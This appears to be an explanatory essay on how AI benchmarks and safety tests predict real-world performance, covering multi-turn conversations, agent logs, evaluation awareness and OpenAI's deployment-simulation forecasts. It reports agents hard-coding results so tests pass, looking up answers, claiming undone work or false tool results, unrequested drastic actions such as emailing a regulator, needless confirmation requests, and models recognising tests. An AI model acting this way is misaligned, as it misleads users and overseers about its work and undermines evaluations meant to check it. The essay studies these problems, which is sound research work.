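In one original instruction, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours. Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting, so the right answer is five hours.

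Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in conversations where another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the original instruction per message. They repeated every conversation ten times. On average, a model's score was 39% lower than when it received the original instruction. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the fall. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then build on it after new information had made it wrong.

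The models' results also became more erratic when an instruction was split across several messages. The difference between a model's 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction averaged about 50 points, more than twice the difference with a single message. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%. A tester who ran each conversation once could therefore have got a very good or a very bad result from the same model.

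The single-message scores were still a good guide to which models were better overall. Among the thirteen models with published scores for all six tasks, the ranking by average score with one message correlates at about 0.95 with the ranking by average score with several. The scores were a less reliable guide on individual tasks. In turning requests into commands for other software, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 on the original instructions and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0. When the same requests arrived in pieces, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.3 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0. A company choosing between these two for that task by their single-message scores would have picked the one that did worse over several messages.

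Repeating what the user had already said recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the original instructions and 59.1 when given them in pieces. It scored 65.3 when every message repeated everything the user had said so far, and 76.6 when only a final message did. A chatbot's developer can automate the first method but not the second, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

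Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, in which the user always stays on the subject and eventually supplies every detail. One reason to doubt this is that few people give one fact per message, although the researchers found a similar loss when they split instructions into only two pieces. Another is that a person can object to a wrong answer, while the simulated user's job was to supply the next fact. Simulated patients predicted real ones poorly in the medical trial, so the size of the drop with real users remains uncertain.

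The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and still found a 33% drop in accuracy, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the drop is relative to accuracy when a single message lists all the pieces. By that measure, the earlier models' drop was about 36%, so the improvement may be only about half as large as it looks.

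Users also change their minds partway through a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models in conversations where the user revises a detail or asks for something different. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to the single-message version of the task. On SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5.1 often used all 100 of its allowed tool calls without finishing. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both did worse as the researchers combined more kinds of change.

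*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from real patients, so its results do not depend on a simulated user. GPT-5's answers averaged 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 by the third. Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 47.3 and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2, so Claude Haiku went from leading GPT-4o by 14 points to trailing it by three. However, follow-up questions may simply be harder than first ones. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same tasks in both conditions.

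### Coding requests as users write them

Other researchers have rewritten SWE-bench tasks to resemble what programmers type. *RealSWE* based its rewriting on recorded conversations between programmers and coding agents. The researchers classified the information in the programmers' requests and in the original issues, then produced several versions of each of 381 tasks with different amounts of that information to see which omissions matter. Stating what the software should do and why the user wants it proved especially important.

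*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) found that programmers mix different kinds of request and switch between them in ways that benchmarks built from reported issues miss. The researchers split existing tasks into several turns and added questions about the code that have checkable answers. They also found that public collections of coding conversations do not represent one another, so reweighting a benchmark to match one collection may make it a worse match for another group of users. They argue that a benchmark should state whose conversations it represents.

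Researchers at Princeton who analysed the reliability of AI agents found that most coped well with technical failures, but some were much more sensitive than others to a paraphrased instruction. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only slightly. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of solving it all five times, which is the figure that matters to someone who uses the agent every day.

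### What agents did to get their scores

An agent's log records every step it takes, so reading the log can show whether the agent reached a correct answer by doing the task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) made 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They used a program built on language models to search some of the logs for shortcuts, violations of instructions and other behaviour.

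On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Some agents raised their scores by guessing from common patterns instead of searching. On two science benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs so that the tests would pass. An agent would find no published answer to a user's new question, and an invented result could do real damage.

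Other logs contained actions that would have been harmful outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Many benchmarks give every failure a score of zero, so an agent that admits it cannot find an answer scores the same as one that leaks the user's card details while trying. Two agents with equal accuracy can therefore pose very different risks.

Some faults in the tests made agents look worse than they were. In about 40% of failed runs on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but withheld it because it was not certain. The benchmark's instructions also conflicted with those of the software running the agents. If an agent could not find the answer, the benchmark required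 it to leave the answer blank, while the software required it to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then gave their reason for not answering as the answer, which lowered their scores.

The most serious fault was in TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its official materials included an agent whose instructions contained examples copied from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only by reading the logs after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results. The scores alone would have shown only that the agent did well.

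Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the logs their program had flagged, which could reveal false alarms but not missed cases, so shortcuts may be more common than they found. Eight cases of looked-up answers are too few to have changed many scores. The logs are enough to establish that models take shortcuts and to identify specific faults for developers to fix, but not to establish that the leaderboard ranks the models wrongly.

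### Construct validity, predictive validity and rules of design

Kapoor and colleagues had chosen their nine benchmarks from a list of 30, looking for tasks with high construct validity, which means that they measure what they are meant to measure. An exam in medical knowledge has construct validity if people who know more medicine score higher. The same exam has predictive validity for patient care only if the patients of high scorers do better. MedQA may well measure medical knowledge, but it did not predict how well people would use a model's advice.

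A test can also predict well without measuring what it appears to measure. Suppose a company finds that the chatbots with the best spelling also give the most accurate tax advice, because careful developers take care over both. A spelling test would be a useful way to choose a tax chatbot until some developer improved only the spelling. Construct validity protects against this, because when a test measures the right quality, developers can raise the score only by improving that quality.

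Reviews of benchmarks mostly examine how researchers build them, not which scores predict performance in use. One review of 445 articles, for example, found convenience sampling in 27% of benchmarks. Comparing public and hidden rankings comes closer to testing prediction. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a planning contest in which the two rankings correlated, which is evidence that the public ranking reflected more than adjustment to the public cases. But the hidden cases were also test cases, so the result does not establish how the teams' systems would perform for customers.

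Several rules of design have direct evidence behind them:

- Engineers should audit a benchmark's tests again after models have attempted them. Three experts had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found faults in many of the hardest ones once it could see where models failed.
- Developers should keep new tasks private, because models from three companies could recall public ones.
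- Testers should repeat each task, since Laban and colleagues found such large differences between runs of the same conversation.
- Someone should read the logs before publishing a score. This is how Kapoor and colleagues caught the leaked examples in TAU-bench.

The case for testing with real people is strong in medicine but rests on one trial of three models. User studies are also expensive, and the 0.95 correlation in Laban and colleagues' results suggests that researchers can often use a cheap test to shortlist models first.

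Other rules depend on judgement. The Princeton researchers recommend that organisations set a minimum level of reliability before they let an agent act without supervision, but the right level depends on how much harm a mistake would do. No experiment can determine how many unanswered questions are as bad as one leaked credit card number. METR's choice of maintainers as the standard is also a judgement. It suits a company whose programmers will maintain the code for years, but it is too strict for someone who needs a script to work once.

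None of these studies tested whether benchmarks that follow such rules predict performance in use better than benchmarks that do not. A test would require scoring many models on both kinds of benchmark and then recording how well the same models worked for their users.

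## Safety tests, and forecasts made from real conversations

Unlike a coding benchmark, which measures whether a language model can do useful work, a safety test measures whether the model does things it shouldn't, such as helping a user plan a crime or claiming to have searched the web when it hasn't. After releasing the model, the developer can check the test's prediction by counting how often the same misbehaviour occurs in real conversations.

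Most safety tests use prompts invented to provoke misbehaviour, or real prompts that provoked it in an earlier model. OpenAI uses a set of the second kind, called Challenging Prompts, to compare models before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on this set with what later happened in ChatGPT. The table shows some of the paper's figures for GPT-5.4.

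| Disallowed content | Share of difficult prompts that produced it | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 produced graphic violence more than twice as often as sexual content on the difficult prompts, but in actual use it produced sexual content eight times as often as graphic violence. The rate on difficult prompts was about 1,200 times the rate in use for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would turn the test rates into the rates in use.

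Difficult prompts show how a model handles the hardest requests. How often it misbehaves in use also depends on how common such requests are and on what it does in ordinary conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 resembles the difficult prompts, and a model misbehaves in 20% of those and in 0.03% of all others. It then misbehaves in 32 of every 100,000 conversations, and only two of those 32 resemble the difficult prompts. A new model that halves the first rate to 10% but raises the second to 0.04% will misbehave in 41 of every 100,000, an increase of more than a quarter.

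### Tests that a model can recognise

A second reason to doubt these scores is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then misbehave after release. A model could also behave worse in a test than in use, if it treats an obviously invented emergency as a game and takes a drastic step that it would not take with real people.

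Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of conventional test, including ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

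Models also mention testing without being asked about it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to an evaluation of its behaviour in 1.2% of cases in a group of tests for scheming, 26.8% in a group of tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018% in real conversations.

A model may detect a test without ever mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six models that anyone can download. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the two versions as a scale from "use" to "test". In every model, this scale separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7,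 where guessing gives 0.5.

Yet a grading program found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions. How test-like a prompt looked in a model's internal activity hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The AUC of 0.7 is only modest evidence of hidden awareness, because it is for the best of many layers in each model and benchmark questions differ from casual conversation in many other ways. The results are better evidence that counting a model's remarks about tests is an unreliable way to measure awareness. Evaluators still act on such counts. Heidari and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable.

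### Suspicious tasks and unconvincing settings

A model may suspect a test because of its task or because the setting is unconvincing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They did the work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor follows a written scenario, plays the user and makes up the output of any software tools the tested model calls. The results can be implausible, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output, so the researchers built a setting that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding program. They worked out Claude Code's tools and messages by recording the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers.

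To test the setting alone, they took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulated setting. The tasks were ordinary in both sets, so only the setting could reveal which records came from a test. They then gave each model a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick out the test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly 62% of the time. Most of the other models did worse than guessing.

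The models did much better when the simulated records gave them an opportunity to sabotage research on AI safety. They often explained their answers by citing the high stakes and sensitive subject, which a more convincing setting cannot hide. Souly and colleagues argue that awareness caused by the task need not spoil a test, because the same task in real use would make the model just as suspicious, so it should behave the same way. This argument holds only if the test closely copies the real task. A scenario writer who adds a dramatic detail to an otherwise routine request may create suspicion that the real request would not.

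None of the four models in the study sabotaged the research. A grading program flagged some cases, but people who read a sample found only false alarms. Two of the models often mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. They accept that their tests would miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

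### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation reduces both problems by starting from real conversations instead of invented ones. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each chosen message. Software removes account details and other identifying information. The new model then replies to the chosen message in an environment that resembles ChatGPT.

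In the third step, an automated search looks through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then settle the list of behaviours to track and write fixed instructions for a language model to grade replies for each one. The share of replies it flags for each behaviour is the forecast. If it flags 20 in 100,000 for harassment, the researchers expect the same rate after release. In the last step, after release, the same grader measures how often these behaviours occur in people's conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare those rates with the forecasts.

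Random sampling includes each kind of conversation about as often as it occurs in current use, so the results don't need reweighting. It also removes most of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, and almost the same share of real ones.

The method still shares one limitation with open-loop driving tests. The new model writes only one reply, so the user cannot react to it, and any earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model. If a new model tended to lead users astray gradually over ten messages, the simulation would capture only one step of this. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

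The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for each of the three later models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

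### What the forecasts got right

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content, the only behaviours that both methods cover. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

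Extremist content accounts for much of this difference. The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time, but three of those five cases concerned extremism. Every model scored 0.0% on the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

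In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation gave correct predictions in eight and the difficult prompts in nine. The simulation was therefore more accurate only for larger changes, which also matter most for a release. Across all 20 behaviours, it predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

To forecast whether a rate will rise or fall, the researchers compare the simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. They correctly forecast that harassment would rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but greatly underestimated the increase. The simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4.

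OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which would turn a real rate of 10 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across all 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because some of the behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and anyone who had seen the previous model's rates could have predicted those large differences.

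Simulation can also uncover misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as if it had done a search. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it in advance this way. This is only one success, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

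### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that each behaviour will occur at the same rate as in the previous model. The simulation did not beat this forecast overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the best and worst results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation | Real rate |
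|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had become three times as common.

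The scoring rule penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed number of cases, so mistakes about common behaviours count most. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead overall. Its success with false claims about tools helped it almost as much as fabricated facts hurt it. Two or three behaviours dominate the average, so this comparison cannot show which method is better.

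The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer does not know before release which behaviours will change. A large simulated change is some evidence that a behaviour will change, but the simulated fall in calculator hacking would have been misleading.

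The evidence that the simulation forecasts better than difficult prompts do is also weaker for rates than for direction. To forecast rates from the difficult prompts, Williams and colleagues used the three earlier models to estimate how scores on the prompts relate to rates in use. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than these for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047).

However, the researchers corrected two errors after they had seen the real rates. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other was that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which favoured the simulation. They therefore do not treat the p-value as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either the no-change forecast or the difficult prompts.

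OpenAI's staff ran the study on the company's private conversations and used its own model as the grader, so outsiders cannot repeat it. The published corrections and the failed comparison with the no-change forecast make the study more credible, but the grader remains a problem because the same GPT-5 model graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it missed half the fabricated facts in both, a forecast could match the later count exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

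### What caused the errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Because these messages came from the new model's users, any remaining difference from the real rate came from the environment. They then measured the effect of different messages by comparing this run with the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2.

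Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. The simulated tools may also have contributed, since calculator hacking involves a web browser. They have since corrected the software difference, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the large errors have gone.

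Changes in users' messages mattered less, but the models in the study were similar to one another. A model with a new ability, such as control of a user's computer, might attract very different requests. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations would reduce this source of error.

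Tool calls remain the harder problem for agents, which can make hundreds of them in one task, many to read or change files. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' output. This second model could consult the record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time and a collection of past tool calls with their results. It also had read-only access to network services.

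They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the instructions for detecting it, so a different detector might still find flaws.

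OpenAI now uses such simulations to compare its newest models. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company could check this forecast by applying the same grader to Astra's real work.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The people who contributed to WildChat got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

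Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to tell that one behaviour is far more common than another, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models is safer.

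Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference. WildChat's conversations were with earlier OpenAI models, so it may also suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies.

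### Making invented tests more realistic

Evaluators still have to invent scenarios to test how a model would act in situations that have not yet occurred. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to make Petri's scenarios more convincing.

They measured success by the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a copy of the tested model ranks a record from a test as more realistic than one from real use. A rate of 50% would mean the model cannot tell the two apart, and 0% would mean it always can. In their main experiment, the real records were 20 conversations from WildChat.

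The first technique, critique refinement, revises the auditor's messages and tool results before the tested model sees them. At each turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses between the old and new versions. After two rounds of this, the four drafts are compared in pairs until one remains.

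| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | Realism win rate, critique refinement | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Refinement made the tests more convincing for all four models, but the rate at which they were identified as tests stayed well above 50%. Opus 4.8 still identified the test in 93% of pairs.

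Using a copy of the tested model as both critic and judge raises a Goodhart's law problem. The method selects whatever that model considers realistic, and the realism win rate then measures success by the same model's judgement. On a separate measure, the Claude models also mentioned testing less often during the refined tests, which is somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.5 seldom mentioned it even in the original tests.

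The refined tests also matched their intended purpose less closely. A test of whether a model will help conceal a fraud may become more believable as the fraud becomes less prominent, until it no longer tests for concealment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for matching the intended purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell slightly for the other three models.

Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the larger fall to GPT-5.5's work as a critic. About 9% of its criticisms took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In a trial of ten scenarios, the tests of GPT-5.5 matched their purpose again when Opus 4.8 was the critic. The gains in realism remained in scenarios that had stayed close to their purpose, so drift from that purpose does not explain them.

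### Why realism moved misbehaviour in both directions

Refinement changed the tests for all four models in much the same way. Harmful requests became less blatant and built up more gradually, and the tests grew longer, but the models differed in how they responded.

Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the ordinary tests was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had no one to turn to. The refined tests did not combine these conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for.

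Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when an ordinary test stated a harmful purpose openly. It more often went along with the same harm when a believable colleague made it part of routine work, even after its reasoning had identified the problem. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done work it had not done, because the longer tests gave it more chances to. It also gave in more readily to a sympathetic user who disagreed with its assessment.

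An unrealistic test can therefore overstate one model's misbehaviour and understate another's. These results do not prove that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test, because the refined tests changed the situations as well as making them more convincing. Even a model with no evaluation awareness might respond differently to a blunt request and a subtle one.

Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) built Gram, an auditing tool similar to Petri, to test whether Google's Gemini agents would commit sabotage. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the study found that measured sabotage fell to near zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. This result does not show how much of the fall came from realism and how much from the reduction in nudges. Removing nudges also changes what a test measures. It suits a test of whether an agent will sabotage its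 work unprompted, but not a test of whether an agent will misbehave when users press it to.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' second technique runs the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, while the auditor still supplies the tasks and the tool results. The realism win rate in coding tests rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the three other models were small enough to be due to chance. Combining the two techniques gave the highest rate for every model, though that rate was only 9% for GPT-5.5.

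Most of these coding tests involved high-stakes tasks, which can themselves make a model suspicious. To avoid this, Ahlqvist and colleagues began tests with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each test with the original session. Even then, neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found that older models could barely distinguish ordinary simulated work from real work. Newer models may be better at detecting simulations, but the two studies used different scaffolds and questions, so the comparison is uncertain.

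OpenAI's simulated coding tasks came much closer to 50%, probably because the simulator had far less to invent. It continued a real task and could consult the original tool results, whereas an auditor that starts from a written scenario has to make up the user and most of the events.

Making tests realistic also takes computing power that evaluators could use to find more failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor a similar amount of computation, enough for 235 turns instead of 30, and let it go back and try different approaches. The worst behaviour it provoked was worse than what was typical of the refined tests, but those attempts were less realistic. Evaluators would choose the longer search to learn what a model can be provoked into doing, and refinement if they suspect that it behaves well only during tests.

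### Rare and severe harms

Deployment simulation cannot replace deliberately difficult tests, because some harms are too rare to appear in a sample. In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A service with a billion conversations would still produce about a hundred such failures, which would be far too many if each one helped someone build a weapon.

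Difficult tests find such failures by concentrating on the requests most likely to cause them. Suppose one user in a million asks for help with a particular weapon, and the model gives dangerous help one time in ten. A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no such failure, but a test with 300 of these requests would produce about 30 failures. The developer would not learn from the test how often users make the request, but does not need to know that to decide that the model should refuse. If the model gives no dangerous help in any of the 300 attempts, the 3/n rule still applies only to requests like those in the test.

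Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A developer could oversample the kinds of real conversation in which serious failures are most likely, then reweight the results to estimate how often those failures occur in real use. This would make better use of a limited number of simulated replies, but it could not cover kinds of conversation that are missing from the records.

Hostile users and new abilities both create such gaps. Once somebody publishes a way to get round a model's safeguards, other people can copy it, just as players could copy the attack on the Go program KataGo. A method absent from last month's conversations could be common next month. Conversations with a model that could only write text also don't show what a new model might do with access to a user's bank account. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave,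 alongside its simulations.
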